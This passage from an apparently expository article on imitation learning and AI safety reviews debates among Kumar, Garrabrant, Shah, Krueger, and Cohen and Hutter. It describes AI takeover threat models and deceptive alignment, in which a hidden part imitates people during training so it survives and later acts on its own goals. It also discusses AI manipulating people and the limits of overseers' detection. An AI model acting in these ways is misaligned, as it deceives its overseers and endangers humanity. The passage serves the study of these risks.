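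**Simulated minds.** A sufficiently detailed model of a person might have experiences, so running it could cause suffering. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the mistreatment of such beings "mind crime". This concern seems more relevant to a very detailed clone than to an IRL system that summarizes a driver with five weights. But an IRL system could use an equally detailed planner, and nobody knows how much detail a model would need to have experiences.

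**Unexpected agents.** People pursue goals, so a network that predicts them may develop a part that pursues goals of its own. Kumar and Garrabrant think human modeling raises this risk only slightly. IRL systems are designed to plan toward a goal, so their main danger is a wrong goal, whereas any planning by a clone would be unintended.

Krueger (2019) argued in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that a flexible network trained to imitate human decisions should learn something like the planning that produced them, but may not learn it exactly. For example, a person might plan only a few years ahead, while the network learns to plan with no time limit. Krueger was very uncertain how much this matters. He noted that small imitation errors might be harmless and that engineers could restrict the network to prevent planning. He also noted that a person may know things the network doesn't,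 in which case the network's solution could look very different from planning.

### The case for human oversight

Kumar and Garrabrant want more research on capable AI that doesn't model people, but they acknowledge it would be difficult. Even a transit system has users, and an engineer who doesn't model them has to specify by hand everything that matters to them.

Rohin Shah gave another reply in a 2021 conversation with Garrabrant. He argued that if people oversee how a system reasons, and not only its answers, the system is likely to learn about people to satisfy them. Shah thinks this oversight could greatly reduce the risk, but engineers who try to keep human models out give up much of it.

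Shah also argued that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task. He illustrated this with made-up numbers: overseeing a physics system's reasoning might multiply the small amount of human information it contains by ten, while overseeing a marketing system's reasoning would add perhaps 1%. Garrabrant agreed that a system without human guidance might learn to reason in ways people find hard to understand.

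They disagreed mainly about what overseers could detect. Garrabrant thought people might learn to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people, but he saw no hope of telling whether a system that models people does so to help or manipulate them. Shah was more optimistic about this and thought the approach with oversight was far more likely to work. He also doubted that ignorance of people would remain a protection, because a much more capable system with its own goals could quickly learn about people once it had a reason to.

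Cloning methods like DAgger add the demonstrator's corrections to the original recordings, which gives the system more human information. For a robot arm, this is probably a good trade, since the corrections are about cups and add little about human weaknesses. But corrections to a system that negotiates with people could teach it more about how to influence them.

### Whether advanced imitators are safe

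Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that a very advanced system trained to imitate people would probably not take control of humanity and cause or allow human extinction. No person has ever gained such control, and very few would accept extinction if they did. A system that did both would therefore be imitating people extremely poorly, when an advanced system should imitate them well.

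This argument can hold even if the clone models humans. A network could represent people in great detail and still be safe in this sense, as long as it used what it learned to act like them. The argument also doesn't rule out many smaller harms, since people lie, steal and cause car crashes.

Critics object that there are no data on what people would do if they suddenly gained total power, so it isn't clear what a faithful imitator would do with that power. Some might choose to rule everyone else. Defenders reply that few would want everyone dead, and that many imitators would probably exist at once, each limiting what the others could do. This reply addresses the risk of extinction better than the risk of domination.

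Cohen and Hutter then rebut six arguments that an advanced imitator would be dangerous anyway. One comes from *Dreams of Friendliness* (Yudkowsky, 2008), which argues that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think. Cohen and Hutter apply the argument to imitators. To predict a person well, an imitator may have to choose what to pay attention to. Suppose some part of it, called the director, makes these choices in order to predict accurately. Most goals are easier to achieve with complete control over humanity, so the director would try to gain that control.

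Cohen and Hutter reply that the director would first have to believe that its choices affect the outside world. A preference for simple explanations should lead it to believe instead that its choices affect only the computation that produces the current prediction, since that belief is simpler and fits everything it has observed.

One objection is that the director needs to know a lot about the Earth to predict people, and the Earth contains the computer it runs on, so the more complicated belief may require no extra information. Cohen and Hutter answer that a description of the Earth includes only the choices the director actually makes, but to plan, the director also has to consider choices it won't make. It would need an additional rule to do this, one that identifies a particular computer and determines how the world would differ if that computer's memory held something else. They think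 this rule makes the belief much more complex.

The argument holds only if the director's sole goal is to make the current prediction accurate. If its goal also included later predictions, it could make those more accurate by steering people toward more predictable behavior. Krueger raised a similar concern in the discussion of his post. Training on recorded data gives a system no built-in reason to influence the world, but he warned that the system might still behave as if it had one, depending on its task and on how engineers choose among trained models.

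As Cohen and Hutter restate it, Krueger's argument is that pursuing a goal optimally is often simpler to describe than pursuing it as a person would. A system that prefers simple explanations might therefore conclude that people are optimal planners, and then act like one. Cohen and Hutter object that a system able to take over the world should be able to tell human plans from optimal ones.

Evidence against optimal planning can build up quickly. Suppose a system initially assigns optimal planning a million times the probability of human planning, because optimal planning is simpler. If each recorded choice is twice as likely under human planning as under optimal planning, the two explanations are about equally probable after 20 choices, and human planning is about a million times more probable after 40.

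The system could still model people as planning like humans in most situations and optimally in a few. Cohen and Hutter consider this too awkward to explain the whole record well. They also reject the idea that a network might learn optimal planning because it is only a small change away from human planning. If a small change would improve the network's predictions, training should make it.

Krueger called a commenter's similar argument very good but wasn't sure it was decisive. He expected a neural network to learn differently from an ideal reasoner that weighs every explanation. It might learn to plan in general before it learned the limits of human planning, which would leave a dangerous period in between. He also doubted that engineers working to a deadline would achieve an imitation indistinguishable from the original. Both replies are about imperfect systems partway through training,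 while Cohen and Hutter's argument is strongest for a finished system that imitates people well.

The other four arguments also describe ways in which something inside an imitator, or in its data, might take over its behavior:

- **Cartesian demon (Christiano, 2016):** The system might come to believe that intelligent beings elsewhere are producing its data, and that they will insert harmful "mistakes" at useful moments. Cohen and Hutter reply that the same data have a simpler explanation without those beings.
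- **Character destiny (Branwen, 2022):** A text imitator might conclude that it is in a story about an AI that takes over, and continue the story. They reply that a human author couldn't write a plan that would really work, so an imitation of one wouldn't either.
- **Rational subroutine (Yudkowsky, 2023):** To imitate human planning, a system must contain the ability to plan, and that part might plan to take over. They reply that producing a plan as part of a prediction doesn't carry it out.
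- **Deceptive alignment (Hubinger and colleagues, 2019):** A part with its own goals might imitate people during training so that it survives, then act on those goals later. They reply that it would have no reason to believe in a world that continues after each training step. They also argue that training would replace a part whose only job is to approve the imitation.

Cohen and Hutter admit that the last point is not conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built. The argument becomes more complicated if the same weights both imitate people and serve the hidden goals.

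### Language models that are no longer pure imitators

Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with systems that use reinforcement learning to plan over long periods, which they do consider an extinction risk. They want regulators to treat the two differently. But today's leading language models don't clearly belong with the imitators. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes the leading models of the time as reinforcement learning systems whose behavior developers keep close to an imitator's.

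The tie is a penalty that grows as the model's behavior departs from the imitator's. If the model always takes an action to which the imitator gives probability q, the penalty is log(1/q) multiplied by a weight the developers choose. An action with a probability of 1% has a penalty of 4.6 before weighting.

Suppose a trusted person would never take some harmful action. If developers could compare the reinforcement learning system with the person directly, the penalty for that action would be infinite. But they have only an imitator, which may be uncertain what the person would do in an unfamiliar situation. If it gives the harmful action a probability of 1%, any weighted reward above 4.6 outweighs the penalty. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues prove that when the imitator is a Bayesian model of a trusted person, the penalty doesn't reliably control a capable reinforcement learning system. So an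 imitator that is safe when it acts by itself can still be a poor safeguard for another system.

They propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022), some of the same researchers had proved a guarantee for an imitator that can consult its demonstrator. The guarantee limits how likely an event can be with the imitator in control if that event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in control throughout. The imitator also needs help less and less often. The guarantee doesn't cover mistakes the demonstrator makes regularly, because those are not unlikely. The proposed safeguard also requires too much computation to use without approximations.
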